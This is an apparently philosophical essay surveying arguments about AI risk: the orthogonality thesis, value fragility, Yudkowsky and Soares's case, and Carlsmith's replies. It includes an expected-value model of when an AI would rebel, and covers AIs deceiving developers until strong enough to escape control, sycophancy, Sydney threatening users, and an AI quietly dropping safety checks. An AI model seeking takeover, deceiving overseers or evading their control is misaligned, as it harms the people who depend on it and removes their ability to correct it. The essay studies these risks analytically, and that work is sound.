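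Häggström's reply removes the equivocation, because both premises can use "intelligence" to mean skill at achieving goals in a wide range of environments. That skill includes looking beyond the task as first framed and understanding ethics. For example, an AI trying to bribe a Go player has to work out whether she would find the offer dishonourable. So an AI with enough of this skill could be out of human control, as premise 1 requires, and could also think about its goals.

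Premise 2 is compatible with the ability to reflect on goals. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is only about which goals an intelligent agent can have, though Müller and Cannon read it as denying that intelligence has anything to do with that ability. People sometimes improve their goals, but this doesn't refute Bostrom. The thesis would be false only if reflection led every sufficiently intelligent agent away from goals like making paperclips.

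But the repaired argument now relies on a substantial assumption, that an agent can judge its goals only by the goals it already has. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why such a clever AI couldn't see that ecosystems matter more than paperclips. Häggström answered that if an AI switched goals for this reason, paperclips had never been its final goal. Its real goal would have been something like making paperclips until something worthier came along. On that definition, no AI could give up a final goal through reasoning. Häggström admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an AI can have a stable final goal of this kind.

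The paperclip maker is also unusually simple because it has only one goal. Müller and Cannon point out that people often reflect on their goals when two of them conflict. A woman who wants both a promotion and evenings with her children can question each desire in light of the other. An AI with several goals might do the same, and its priorities could change a great deal. But the result would depend on its initial goals. If none of them involved people, resolving conflicts among them would give it little reason to start caring about us.

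Häggström, developing a suggestion from Stuart Armstrong, pictures an AI's changing goal as a path through the space of possible goals. The path could end almost anywhere if the orthogonality thesis is right, but would always end at the same point if reflection always leads to the true morality. There might also be a limited number of end points, in which case developers would need to give the AI a starting goal that would lead to a good one.

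### Hume and Kant on what reason can do

Long before anyone built a computer, philosophers disagreed about whether reason can choose our goals. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume held that beliefs can't move anyone to act without some desire. He wrote in *A Treatise of Human Nature* that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger.

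On Hume's view, reason can still change some desires. A man who wants a medicine because he thinks it will cure his cough will stop wanting it when he learns it won't. But he wanted the medicine only as a means, and he still wants to be rid of the cough.

If Hume is right, a superhuman reasoner would give up instrumental goals that rested on mistakes but keep whatever final goals its training had given it. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a self-driving car, which doesn't spontaneously start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 as it becomes a better driver.

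Immanuel Kant thinks that reason itself limits what we may aim at. One of his tests is whether you could want everyone to act on the principle you are acting on. Suppose a man borrows money by promising to repay it, but doesn't intend to. If everyone in need of money did this, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan would fail. Kant thinks reason therefore forbids the false promise, however badly the man wants the money.

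Müller and Cannon summarise Kant as holding that more rational beings have better moral insight and better motivation to act on it. A superhuman reasoner in this sense would be safer than any human. But a system that plans better than people may lack the rest of what Kant meant by reason. A Kantian has the best grounds for calling the feared AI alien, because it would lack part of what makes humans rational.

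Bostrom thinks the orthogonality thesis could hold even if Hume is wrong and some beliefs can motivate an agent by themselves. The agent might have desires strong enough to override those beliefs, or it might be extremely intelligent without ever forming them. Whether the thesis holds depends partly on definitions, since what Bostrom means by "intelligence" is narrower than what some philosophers call "rationality". His narrow sense is the useful one for predicting what a system will do, and an AI that took over a country would be just as dangerous if it were irrational in Kant's sense.

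### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Bostrom illustrates the distinction with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, even though he minds the pain as much as anyone would when Tuesday comes.

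Parfit thinks this man's preferences are irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, because the man could still be superb at planning and so count as highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an online essay whose author gives AI about an 8% chance of ending humanity, uses the same case against Bostrom. It argues that a sufficiently intelligent agent would realise that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is, and would recognise other arbitrary goals as arbitrary too.

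Realising this might not change the man's preferences, though. Suppose that on Sunday he chooses to have a tooth out on Tuesday without anaesthetic rather than on Thursday with only a little soreness. A friend then offers him a pill that would make him care about Tuesdays like everyone else. It would only spare him pain on Tuesdays, so on Sunday he sees no point in taking it. In the dentist's chair he regrets his choice, but by then it is too late. A reader's comment on *John Danaher on The Superintelligent Will* makes much the same point, that the change never looks worthwhile to him at a time when it would help. He is stuck with his preferences for the same reason as the paperclip maker.

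Parfit's man may seem irrational partly because he can predict that he will regret his choices every Tuesday. The paperclip maker has no such regret to expect, so we could agree with Parfit about the man and still find nothing irrational about wanting paperclips. Also, even if reason requires the man to care about all of his own pain, it takes a further argument to show that reason requires him, or an AI, to care about anyone else's.

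Häggström lists what would have to be true for reflection to reliably correct a superintelligent AI's goals:

- There are objective moral truths.
- Any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them.
- Any such agent that knows them will act on them.

He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". He doubts it holds but concedes that most of his reply to Müller and Cannon would fail if it did.

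Human history is evidence against the third condition, at least if intelligence is enough to know what is right. Thomas Jefferson condemned slavery in writing but enslaved more than 600 people over his lifetime. A Kantian could reply that he never fully grasped the wrong, or that he wasn't fully rational. But then a superintelligent AI could fail in either way too.

Even if all three conditions held, the morally right thing to do might be bad for humans. Bostrom considers the possibility that the right thing to do is to maximise pleasure. An AI that acted on this might replace us with matter arranged to produce more pleasure per kilogram than a human brain does. Müller and Cannon themselves think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best.

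Häggström thinks uncertainty about whether reflection would correct an AI's goals should lower our estimate of the risk, but not to zero. To use invented numbers, suppose the risk of catastrophe would be 10% if reflection didn't correct the goals, and there is a 20% chance that it would correct them in our favour. The overall risk is then 0.8 × 10%, or 8%.

### Understanding a wish and caring about it

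Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist, also rejects the orthogonality thesis, but her objection doesn't depend on moral truth. Russell had imagined a superintelligent climate system that is given the job of returning carbon dioxide to preindustrial levels and decides to do it by reducing the human population to zero. In *We shouldn’t be scared by ‘Superintelligent AI’*, Mitchell (2019) replied that a really intelligent machine could not so badly misunderstand what people want. She argued that general intelligence can't exist without common sense, values and social judgment, and that these would temper the machine's pursuit of its objectives.

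She suspects that even our emotions and apparent biases are inseparable parts of general intelligence, though she says she can't prove it. She cites Douglas Hofstadter's suggestion that a thinking computer might not be able to add fast, because its conscious thought would have no more access to its circuits than ours has to our neurons. The language model's false account of how it added 36 and 59 fits this suggestion rather well.

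In an article published shortly before Mitchell's, Russell answers a similar objection from the roboticist Rodney Brooks. Brooks thought that a program clever enough to subvert human society would have to understand the problems it was causing for people. Russell agrees that it might well understand them. But if its goal leaves out what people value, it won't count harm to those things as a problem.

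Understanding what someone wants is different from caring whether they get it. A fraudster who empties a widow's bank account knows that she wants to keep her savings, and he uses that knowledge to win her trust. Similarly, the climate AI may know that nobody who asked for less carbon dioxide wanted to die. That knowledge would help it if it were trying to do what people meant, but if it were trying only to reduce carbon dioxide, the knowledge would mostly help it predict who would resist.

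Some machines go wrong because they understand too little. In Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?*, Mitchell describes a programmer who wanted his robot vacuum to stop bumping into furniture. He rewarded it for speed and penalised it when its front bumper hit something, so it learned to drive backwards. A machine that understood his purpose might have done better, but only if it had some reason to serve it.

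Russell's reply doesn't settle another of Mitchell's arguments. She thinks developers couldn't simply insert a goal into a generally intelligent system, and that its goals would have to develop, like ours, through a social and cultural upbringing. If she is right, such a system might come to care about people as it learns to understand them.

In an interview with Harris (2021), in *Existential risk from AI*, she considered human sociopaths as a counterexample. She said they have emotions and grew up among other people but have some kind of deficit, and she accepted that they can be fairly intelligent and do great damage. That seems to concede Russell's main point, since it means someone can grow up among other people and become intelligent without caring much about them. Asked whether a badly raised superintelligence could be an existential risk, she said it was possible but very distant.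 So she and Russell disagree partly about how likely such a system is, and an argument about the nature of intelligence can't settle that.

The disagreement is also partly about words. Russell and Mitchell debated the issue on the Munk Debates podcast in 2021. *Stuart Russell and Melanie Mitchell on Munk Debates*, a commentary on the episode, suggests that Russell used "intelligent" to mean able to steer the future flexibly towards many possible goals, while Mitchell used it to mean something closer to friendly and helpful. The climate system would be a threat if it could carry out its plan, even if we adopted Mitchell's usage and called it unintelligent.

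### When instrumental reasoning is a danger peculiar to machines

If Hume is right, people, like machines, reason only instrumentally. The lawyer who became a teacher found that she cared about something else more than money, and her reasoning helped her act on it. An AI that cared nothing for people would have different desires from hers, but it could reason just as she does.

Merely instrumental reasoning is a danger unique to machines only if people can use reason to judge their final goals and an AI could become more capable than us without gaining this ability. This also assumes that the ability does much to stop people from causing great harm, and that nothing else would similarly restrain an AI.

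The assumption about human restraint is the hardest to defend. Adolf Eichmann, who organised the deportation of Jews to Nazi death camps, claimed at his 1961 trial to have lived by Kant's moral principles. Reflection can also make people's goals worse, as when a student argues himself into joining a terrorist group. *Position Paper* (2025) argues that an AI agent whose values suit everyone is no more realistic than a human whose values do.

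Reflection may protect us better as a society than as individuals, because people who think about the same order don't all reach the same conclusion. A general planning a coup has to worry that some of his officers will think it over and refuse. If he relied on a thousand copies of one AI instead, they might all think it over and agree.

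## The danger from goals unlike human goals

If developers can't count on reflection to correct an AI's goals, the goals it gets from training matter a great deal. The orthogonality thesis allows for a highly capable AI with a bad goal but doesn't show that such an AI is likely. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, go much further in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They argue that anything like today's methods will produce a superintelligent AI that has goals no human would have, and that everyone will die as a result.

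In this argument, the AI's goals are unlike human goals, but its reasoning about how to achieve them could be as ordinary as the stamp collector's.

### The argument of Yudkowsky and Soares

Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a critical essay from November 2025, reconstructs the core of the book like this:

1. Current training methods, or anything like them, will leave an AI with a complex tangle of strange drives that happened to produce high-scoring behaviour in training.
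2. The world that such an AI would most want is basically worthless by human standards.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and reshape it to suit its drives.
4. So if people build superintelligent AI with these methods, it will take over and create a world that humans would find worthless.

The first step relies on training scoring what a system does, whatever its motive. A shop owner who can see only the till will keep both an honest cashier and one who is afraid of getting caught, because both give the right change. Similarly, many different sets of drives could produce the same good behaviour in an AI, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the ones that training produces will be strange.

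A strange drive could be harmless if the AI could satisfy it completely, as a person can satisfy a wish for a cup of tea. But Yudkowsky and Soares argue that in a large mixture of drives, at least one will probably be open-ended, so the AI would always expect to do slightly better by using "a little more matter and energy". People need these too, and eventually the AI would leave none for us. It could do this without hating anyone.

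The third step requires an AI far more capable than people. *The Problem*, an online essay about the danger of superintelligence, argues that AI progress won't stop at the human level. In board games and in predicting protein structures, AI systems spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before far surpassing them. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's largely critical review of the book, accepts that a superintelligence with long-term goals and no specific wish for us to live well would wipe out humanity. Whether an AI would have such goals is a separate question. The book's main evidence on this point is a comparison with human evolution.

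### What natural selection made people want

Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who passed on more of their genes, whether through their own children or through relatives they helped. Biologists call this inclusive genetic fitness. Our ancestors wanted sex and rich food rather than inclusive genetic fitness, a concept they didn't have. In their surroundings, these desires usually led to surviving children.

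Technology then gave people new ways to satisfy the same desires. Condoms, for example, let people have sex without having children. Yudkowsky gives an example about food, in which aliens know that our sense of taste evolved to find energy-rich food and try to predict what we will most enjoy. They might guess bear fat with honey and salt flakes. Somebody later made this dish and described it in a post titled *And it was surprisingly good*. So the aliens would have been right about the sort of thing people like, but they wouldn't have predicted that shops would sell ice cream.

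Yudkowsky and Soares expect something similar from AI. Its drives may lead to helpful behaviour in training, where being helpful is the best way to satisfy them. A superintelligence could invent new ways to satisfy those drives, as humans did with ice cream, and what it most wanted might then have nothing to do with helping anyone. This could happen without the AI deceiving its developers during training, just as people use contraception without any long-held plan to defeat natural selection.

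Human evolution shows that an optimisation process can produce an intelligent creature that doesn't care about what the process selected for, even once the creature understands it. But this is a single case, and natural selection couldn't look ahead, whereas developers can deliberately search for situations in which an AI behaves badly and then retrain it. Carlsmith thinks a similar search among early humans would quickly have shown that they didn't care about genetic fitness as such.

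### Whether values must be exactly right

The second step, from strange drives to a worthless world, comes from an older idea called *value fragility*. This is the claim that if an agent's values differ even slightly from ours, and it optimises the world for them hard enough, the result will be worth almost nothing to us. In an October 2024 lecture, Carlsmith compares a libertarian, who puts liberty first, with a utilitarian, who wants as much total welfare as possible. They may agree about many of the choices a government faces today, but if each could rearrange every atom in the universe, they would probably produce very different worlds.

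Suppose a new town has 100 hectares of land, and a plan's value to future residents is the hectares of homes multiplied by the hectares of parks. An AI planner counts only homes. Given a choice between a plan with 40 hectares of each and one with 30 of each, it picks the first, as the residents would. But if it can divide the land however it likes, it covers all 100 hectares with homes. The plan's value is then 100 × 0 = 0, whereas an even split would have given 50 × 50 = 2,500.

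The AI would do far less harm if it cared about both but gave homes a little too much weight, maximising homes^0.6 × parks^0.4. It would then choose 60 hectares of homes and 40 of parks, which is worth 2,400 to the residents, or 96% of the value of the best possible plan. Whether a small error is disastrous therefore depends on the kind of error, and in this example the disastrous kind is leaving out something essential.

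Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to differ from ours by more than this. In a comment that Carlsmith quotes, he says he isn't picturing an AI that values love and happiness but not music and freedom. He expects training to get a few things roughly right, but the AI's ideal version of those things to be wildly different from what its developers had hoped. In the town example, an AI might count any heated box as a home. That would seem fine while it was choosing between ordinary houses, but the plan with the most homes by its count would be a field of heated shoeboxes.

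Carlsmith says nobody has rigorously worked out the theoretical case for value fragility. But he accepts, for the sake of argument, that extreme optimisation for slightly wrong long-term values would produce a roughly worthless world. He also accepts that current methods probably can't get such values exactly right. His main reply is that developers don't have to get them exactly right, because they don't have to build an AI that optimises for long-term values in this way.

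Carlsmith uses two of Yudkowsky's terms to explain the alternative. A *sovereign* AI has values so good that people could safely let it optimise the whole future without ever correcting it. A *corrigible* AI has imperfect values but still doesn't take over, and in the usual sense it also lets people correct it or shut it down. Carlsmith thinks developers should aim for something like a corrigible AI, one that follows instructions safely. As he understands them, Yudkowsky and Soares agree that corrigible AI is the better goal for now but expect attempts to build it to fail.

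He thinks even a sovereign AI with perfect values would probably take over, because it could do more good by controlling the world than by leaving fallible people in charge. How much an AI's goals differ from human goals therefore mainly affects what it does after it has seized power.

### Human concepts in the training data

Carlsmith also questions whether AI drives will be so strange. Natural selection couldn't have given early humans a desire for inclusive genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it. A language model, by contrast, learns what people mean by "helpful", "harmless" and "honest" in pretraining, before reinforcement learning has had much effect on its behaviour. When developers then reward honest answers, the model already has a concept of honesty that could guide what it does.

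Understanding what people want does not guarantee good motives, since a fraudster also understands what his victim wants. Carlsmith claims only that having human concepts early makes an AI's motives more likely to use them. He calls a motive human-like if it uses human concepts, even if no human has ever had it, so an AI that wants to fill the universe with what we would call paperclips has a human-like motive. Pretraining may therefore make an AI's goals easier to describe without making them more acceptable.

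He finds the record of current models fairly encouraging. Quite basic training has produced assistants that behave reasonably in many situations their training didn't cover, which would be surprising if their minds were extremely alien. He complains that some pessimists count only the bad cases. They took Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that threatened some of its users in 2023, as evidence that alignment is hard. By the same logic, each chatbot that doesn't behave like Sydney should count as at least some evidence that alignment is easier than they feared.

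One reader replied in a comment that Yudkowsky and Soares were already pessimistic before Sydney, and that they don't consider good behaviour in new situations to be much evidence. An AI that cares only about reward will work well for as long as it can't escape its developers' control, so its good behaviour doesn't show what it would do if it could escape. This position is consistent, but if good and bad behaviour in current models both reveal little about superintelligence, the case for pessimism has to rest mostly on theory and on the comparison with evolution.

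Carlsmith thinks it quite plausible that AI motives would look very strange if we really understood them, and that the motives of more powerful systems would too. The rest of his reply assumes that the pessimists are right about this.

### From strange drives to a takeover

An AI could have a strange drive without having the kind of long-term goals about outcomes that make power useful. For example, training might leave an AI with a compulsion to use semicolons, which it could satisfy in every reply without needing any power.

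The argument that at least one drive will be open-ended assumes that the AI has many drives. Carlsmith sees no strong argument for that assumption in the book. Training might instead produce an AI that cares about one odd thing, such as its own version of reward. That drive could also be open-ended, but we could no longer safely assume that the AI had an open-ended drive.

Some unintended drives might also be easy to satisfy. *The Case for Satiating Cheaply Satisfied AI Preferences* considers an AI that wants a grader to give its work a high score. Developers could give it that score, as long as nobody had caught it behaving dangerously and doing so didn't make it less useful or more ambitious. This wouldn't work for every such AI. One that wanted to be ever more certain of its score might behave like Bostrom's AI that keeps checking its 32 paperclips.

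Gallow's distinction between what is valuable to have and what is worth pursuing applies here too, since even an AI with an open-ended drive might decide that the downsides of a takeover outweigh the benefits. Carlsmith argues that Yudkowsky and Soares effectively assume a takeover would have no downsides for the AI. If it had none, any benefit would make it worthwhile.

He takes more seriously the possibility that companies will create ambitious AI on purpose. They will want systems that can work for years toward real-world results, such as growing a business. He sees little commercial demand for an AI that cares about the whole future of the galaxy, and he hopes that an AI could pursue long-term results only because its instructions call for them. But he concedes that some useful systems will have at least some reason to seek power, so developers will have to give them stronger reasons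 not to.

### Motives about actions

Those stronger reasons could be motives about the AI's own actions. An agent that wants to minimise the number of lies in the world might tell one lie now to prevent five later. An honest person, as Carlsmith describes her, doesn't say something if it is a lie, even if she foresees that she will tell five lies later as a result. An AI could treat instructions the same way, by asking whether each action follows them. It would let people shut it down if they told it to, even though it could then follow no more instructions. The coherence theorems don't rule out agents like this.

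Carlsmith thinks motives of this kind tolerate more error than goals about the whole future. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout the AI's training but differs from it in some unusual cases. As an invented example, suppose schmonesty permits false statements about the weather on Neptune. This would not make the AI more likely to take over. A difference from honesty would be dangerous only if it permitted a lie that could gain the AI power.

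People's ideas of honesty also differ a little. Bob and Sally may disagree about some far-fetched cases, but if you trust Sally to be honest in an unusual situation, their disagreement is little reason to expect Bob to lie in it.

He compares picking out the cats in a pile of new photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. An image classifier can do the first task well enough even if its concept of a cat is slightly odd. Errors in the concept matter more in the second task, because a search for the highest-scoring image is likely to end up wherever the concept is most mistaken. An AI that rejects dishonest options and then chooses among the rest is doing something more like sorting photographs. Even if it did look for the most schmonest action, that action probably wouldn't be a takeover.

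Carlsmith points out that nobody has argued in any detail for the "fragility of corrigibility". This is the claim that an AI whose reasons for refusing power differed slightly from the right ones would probably seek power catastrophically, even if it behaved perfectly in tests. The book's conclusion depends on a claim like this, and arguing that the AI's ideal world would be worthless to us doesn't establish it.

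There are other reasons to doubt that such motives would hold, and Carlsmith discusses several:

- *Unblocked routes.* If an AI won't lie, it may find a way to take over without lying. Any list of forbidden actions could leave something out.
- *Weight.* An AI that gives honesty too little weight will lie when the stakes are high enough. If it gives honesty absolute priority, it may become useless because it is so anxious to avoid the slightest chance of saying something false.
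- *Successors.* An AI that won't lie might build another AI that will.

A reader adds in a comment that training may give an AI only an outer layer of rules around a planner that aims for results. The cleverer the planner became, the better it would be at getting around the rules. This may be the most serious objection to Carlsmith's proposal, since companies want their systems to get results.

But all of these problems can arise even if the AI's motives are familiar ones. An ambitious politician with an ordinary idea of honesty can also mislead voters without technically lying. Carlsmith notes that, by the same reasoning, an AI with enough routes to power would take over even if it shared our moral ideals exactly.

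### Four factors in a decision to rebel

To work out when an AI would rebel, Carlsmith, in an essay from February 2025, compares its best option that involves rebelling with its best option that doesn't. Four factors affect the choice:

- *Satisfaction* is how good the AI finds its best option without rebelling.
- *Ambition* is how much it values the power it would gain.
- *Inhibition* is how much it dislikes what it would have to do to get that power.
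- *Failure aversion* is how much it wants to avoid trying and failing.

His example is an employee who could steal about $10 million by hacking into her company's payment system. She thinks she has an even chance of getting away with it. Her satisfaction depends on how much she likes her job and her salary. Her ambition is how much she wants $10 million that she could spend only while living abroad under a false name. Her inhibition includes her reluctance to lie and steal, and her failure aversion includes her fear of prison.

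An example with invented numbers shows how the factors combine. Suppose an AI values continued good behaviour at 0.9, a successful takeover at 1 and a failed attempt at 0. If it has a 0.95 chance of success, attempting a takeover is worth 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 to it, which is more than 0.9, so it makes the attempt. If its chance of success is only 0.8, the attempt is worth 0.8, so it continues to behave well.

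Now suppose the chance of success is 0.95 again, but the AI is averse to the deception and violence involved, and this aversion lowers the value of trying by 0.1. Rebelling is then worth 0.85, so the AI behaves. Making failure worse for the AI would have the same effect. If it had no such aversion but failure were worth −2, rebelling would be worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × (−2), which is also 0.85.

More generally, let *p* be the chance of success, *f* the value of failure and *c* the amount subtracted for the aversion. This AI rebels if *p* + (1 − *p*) × *f* − *c* > 0.9.

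The formula doesn't include what the AI wants power for, but strange goals could still change the numbers that go into it. An AI that got nothing it cared about from ordinary work might value good behaviour at only 0.3, and would then rebel even with a 0.8 chance of success.

People can act on all of these factors at once. Carlsmith notes that societies prevent crime partly by making it difficult and partly by teaching children that it is wrong, and neither has to work perfectly by itself. Developers could similarly restrict what an AI can do while also training it to refuse.

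### Why more power weakens these protections

Carlsmith concedes that this combination of protections could fail against a superintelligence. If an AI could take over very easily and in many ways, it would have little reason to fear failure. Its inhibitions would matter less too, because it could look for a route that avoided whatever it disliked doing.

If the AI's chance of success in the invented example rises to 0.999 and it finds a route to power that it hardly minds taking (an aversion of 0.01), rebelling becomes worth 0.989. The AI would then rebel even if it were still as averse to the original route as before. Making it happier with its current position wouldn't help much either, because it would still rebel if it valued good behaviour at 0.98.

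So his optimism is mainly about AI of intermediate capability. He hopes such systems will follow instructions about as reliably as current models do and will help people work out how to make their successors safe. He also thinks people should try to avoid a situation where one AI could easily take over, though he finds it worryingly plausible that a superintelligence would have that much power, especially if AI improved quickly.

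He also concedes that strange motives make it harder to foresee how an AI's training will generalise. If we knew that a system recognised cats exactly as people do, we could expect it to make roughly human mistakes. We have less basis for predicting how a system will apply a stranger concept, such as schmonesty. Strange drives could also lead an AI to deceive people. If it realised that its ideal world would be worthless to us, it would have a reason to behave well until it was strong enough to stop.

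Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly face situations radically unlike its training because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's capability only in settings where it had no chance to rebel, and test it thoroughly before using it for anything important. They could also keep training it on the kind of work it was doing. This depends on developers being patient and careful, which competition between companies makes harder.

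Carlsmith ends up closer to the pessimists than his criticisms might suggest. He thinks an AI with strange drives might refuse power, but that relying on it to do so "seems extremely dangerous" if it is smarter than humans. He wants people to find another way before they build full superintelligence. His reply refutes the claim that strange motives make catastrophe nearly certain, but it doesn't show that the risk is small, and he doesn't claim that it does.

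### Hanson's charge of "othering"

The economist Robin Hanson objects that talk of powerful and different AI triggers a "general fear-of-difference heuristic", and he considers "hate" and "intolerance" fair words for the resulting attitude. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, Carlsmith reconstructs Hanson's argument. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. Hanson thinks both expectations are false. If he is right, the extra fear is just partiality towards our own group.

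Hanson gives two reasons to think the contrast is false. First, future AIs will be fairly similar to us, because companies will design them to fill roles that humans now fill, and laws and social pressures will restrain them as they restrain people. Second, future humans will be very different from us. Human values have changed enormously over the centuries. He thinks this was mostly because of competition, accident and economic change, and much less because people reasoned their way to better values. He expects values to keep changing this way, with or without AI.

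Carlsmith agrees that people have a long history of mistaking harmless differences for dangerous ones, but he thinks some differences justify fear. For example, it isn't prejudice to keep someone who likes to murder people away from power. He also finds Hanson's first reason weak, because an AI could fit smoothly into the economy without sharing our values, and laws may not restrain AIs that hold most of the real power.

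The second reason is harder to dismiss, but Carlsmith argues that it doesn't support Hanson's conclusion. Suppose that human values would drift until our descendants created a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. Anyone who cares about the future would still have reason to worry about AI, and would have reason to worry about future humans too.

Hanson replies, in effect, that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't fix our values in advance. Carlsmith thinks this is the wrong test, because almost anyone is glad to have the values they ended up with. Beings who wanted as much suffering as possible would also be glad that we hadn't interfered with their values. A better test is whether the Greeks would be glad, on reflection, that they hadn't made us more like them. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, he would have been glad that later generations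 abolished it. But Hanson can't easily use this answer, since he denies that reasoning explains most of the change in values.

Carlsmith still feels uneasy about controlling the values of future people, and he thinks plans to control the values of AIs should prompt the same unease. This seems right. Hanson's argument shows that AI's difference from us can't be the only reason to object to it, because we accept a good deal of difference in our own descendants, but it doesn't show that strange AI is safe.

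In a comment on the essay, a reader draws out another part of Hanson's view, that AIs wouldn't necessarily unite against us. Clever people could perhaps defeat everyone else if they united, but they don't think of themselves as one side and have little to gain from uniting. AIs with different goals might be just as divided, and any that proposed a rebellion to the others would risk exposure. Another reader replies that the outcome for humans might be much the same either way, unless many of the AIs were reliably aligned.

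### Human differences with the same power

Nothing in the arguments for value fragility is specific to machines, so they should also apply to people. In his lecture, Carlsmith imagines superintelligent versions of you, your best friend and your mother, each optimising the universe as hard as possible for their own values. If tiny differences in values can ruin the result, you should fear your mother's ideal universe almost as much as a machine's. Most people would find that hard to believe, and if it is false, the arguments prove too much.

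The invented town suggests how these arguments might prove too much, by making even small differences between people's goals seem dangerous. If you and your mother both want homes and parks but weigh them slightly differently, her ideal town would be nearly as good for you as your own. It would be worthless to you only if she didn't care at all about one of the two. Two ordinary people probably share most of the essentials, whereas an AI could easily lack one. Carlsmith accepts a version of this answer, because AIs differ from humans much more than humans differ from one another.

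Even modest differences between people's goals can concern what matters most to them. One person may think a good future must contain wild animals, while another sees only suffering in those animals' lives and would rather there were none. Today they argue about hunting and nature reserves, but with unlimited power, either could create a world the other would find horrifying.

Human and alien goals seem to differ more when judged by whether people would survive, which is a much lower standard than an ideal future. Most people want there to be other people. A human with unlimited power and slightly unusual values might well become a tyrant, but he would probably keep most of his subjects alive, even if he only wanted company. An AI whose drives had nothing to do with people would not have that reason to keep them alive.

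An AI with vast resources that cared mostly about its own strange projects, but gave a small weight to what humans want, might leave us the Earth and take the rest of the galaxy. Carlsmith thinks that such kindness may be difficult to train into an AI, and that humans probably acquired theirs through accidents of history that won't be repeated by default, but he leaves open whether it might arise more easily. He also thinks it isn't clear that the personas of current AI models are far from the human range. Developers, he thinks, could perhaps bring them closer to some human ideals of virtue than many people are.

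## The danger from minds that humans cannot predict

A developer who gave an AI excellent goals would still need a way to tell that she had succeeded. With people, we get much of this assurance without trying, and we rarely notice it. A mother who leaves her son with a new babysitter hasn't tested how the babysitter would react to a fire or a stranger at the door, but she can guess, because she knows roughly what she would do herself. In one version of the alien-mind argument, AI is dangerous because we can't make such guesses about it. Its unfamiliar reasoning is a danger only indirectly, because it takes away this protection.

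The argument goes like this:

1. People foresee and trust one another largely by using their own minds as a model.
2. This fails for a mind that works differently.
3. We could still learn how such a mind has behaved so far, but that knowledge breaks down in new situations.
4. So people will discover a powerful system's errors too late to correct them.

The argument depends on the AI making serious errors, since a mind that nobody could predict might still behave well. The AI doesn't have to have a hostile goal.

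### Using one's own mind as a model

If a colleague picks up an empty cup and walks towards the kitchen, you know what she is doing without needing a theory of her. A cup means much the same to her as it does to you, and you both get thirsty. What her thought about the cup leads her to do depends on everything else in her mind, which is similar to yours, so you can put yourself in her place and imagine what you would do next. Psychologists call this simulation, and they disagree about how much of our understanding of other people it explains.

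Some of that understanding comes from observing other people. A man who enjoys heights can predict that his sister will stay off the balcony, because he has seen her refuse before. But he still draws on his own experience of fear.

An AI might have thoughts that match ours one by one but lead to different actions. A person who finishes a report feels relief and wants to go home. An AI could call the same reports "finished" as a person would, but have nothing that corresponds to the relief or the desire to go home, so we couldn't predict its next action from our own experience of finishing things.

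The more an AI differs from us, the less reliably we can predict it by simulating its thinking in our own minds. Language models learned from human writing, and users often guess correctly how a chatbot will respond to a complaint or a joke. Superficial differences, such as whether the AI gets angry or is slow at arithmetic, matter little. It matters more whether its abilities come from the same underlying processes as ours, most of which nobody understands yet. If they do, we have a better chance of following its thinking, though developers might then be able to scale up such a mind very quickly.

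People who predict an AI's behaviour by imagining themselves in its place may also not notice when this method fails, because it always produces some answer. Most people would realise that an AI needn't be afraid of the dark. They are less likely to notice that they are assuming it plans as humans do, by starting with a rough outline and filling in the details, because every planner they have known well was human.

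### Cues of honesty

People also judge honesty from behaviour that is hard to control. Most of us get nervous and struggle to act normally when we lie, and our ancestors may have evolved these signs together with the ability to notice them. We have no reason to expect an AI to show the same signs. On a video call, it could hold your gaze and answer without hesitation whether or not it was telling the truth.

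Developers also train AI systems by rewarding answers that people approve of, which can lead to *sycophancy*, the tendency to flatter users or hide unwelcome facts. Because an AI's friendly manner may come from this training, it is weaker evidence of good intentions than the same manner in a person.

Passing the bar exam is weaker evidence that an AI could practise law than that a person could. Someone who passes has usually learned a lot that the exam doesn't test, such as when to ask a senior colleague for help. An AI could get the same mark without having learned any of this.

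We may not lose as much as this suggests, because the cues we use to judge people aren't very reliable. In experiments, people are usually only slightly better than chance at telling lies from truths. When the stakes are high, we rely more on references, contracts and audits, and some of these could work for AI too. Developers can also check AI in ways that nobody can check a person. They can put the same model through thousands of variations of one situation, or examine the computation behind an answer, as in the experiment that replaced "spider" with "ant".

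### Predicting results from goals

A beginner who plays chess against a grandmaster can't predict her moves. If he could, he would play as well as she does. But he can be almost certain that he will lose, because he knows that she wants to win and is very good at it. He could make the same prediction about a chess program whose reasoning was nothing like his.

So the second premise is too strong if it means we can predict nothing about a mind we can't simulate. Knowing its goal and estimating its skill can be enough to predict a result.

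We can predict what a mind will do from its goal only if we have the right goal. Someone who has watched a chess grandmaster win a hundred tournament games will probably bet on her to beat her young nephew, and will lose the bet if she lets him win. Her record fits "win every game" just as well as "win when it matters". An AI's behaviour in training can also fit several goals, and a developer who assumes the wrong one may make confident predictions that turn out badly wrong.

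Knowing an AI's goal helps us predict only the things that goal covers. If a taxi driver wants to reach the station by noon, his passenger can expect to arrive on time, but she can't tell whether he will run a red light. Similarly, a company might correctly predict that an AI will cut the company's costs by a tenth without knowing which safety checks the AI will drop to achieve that.

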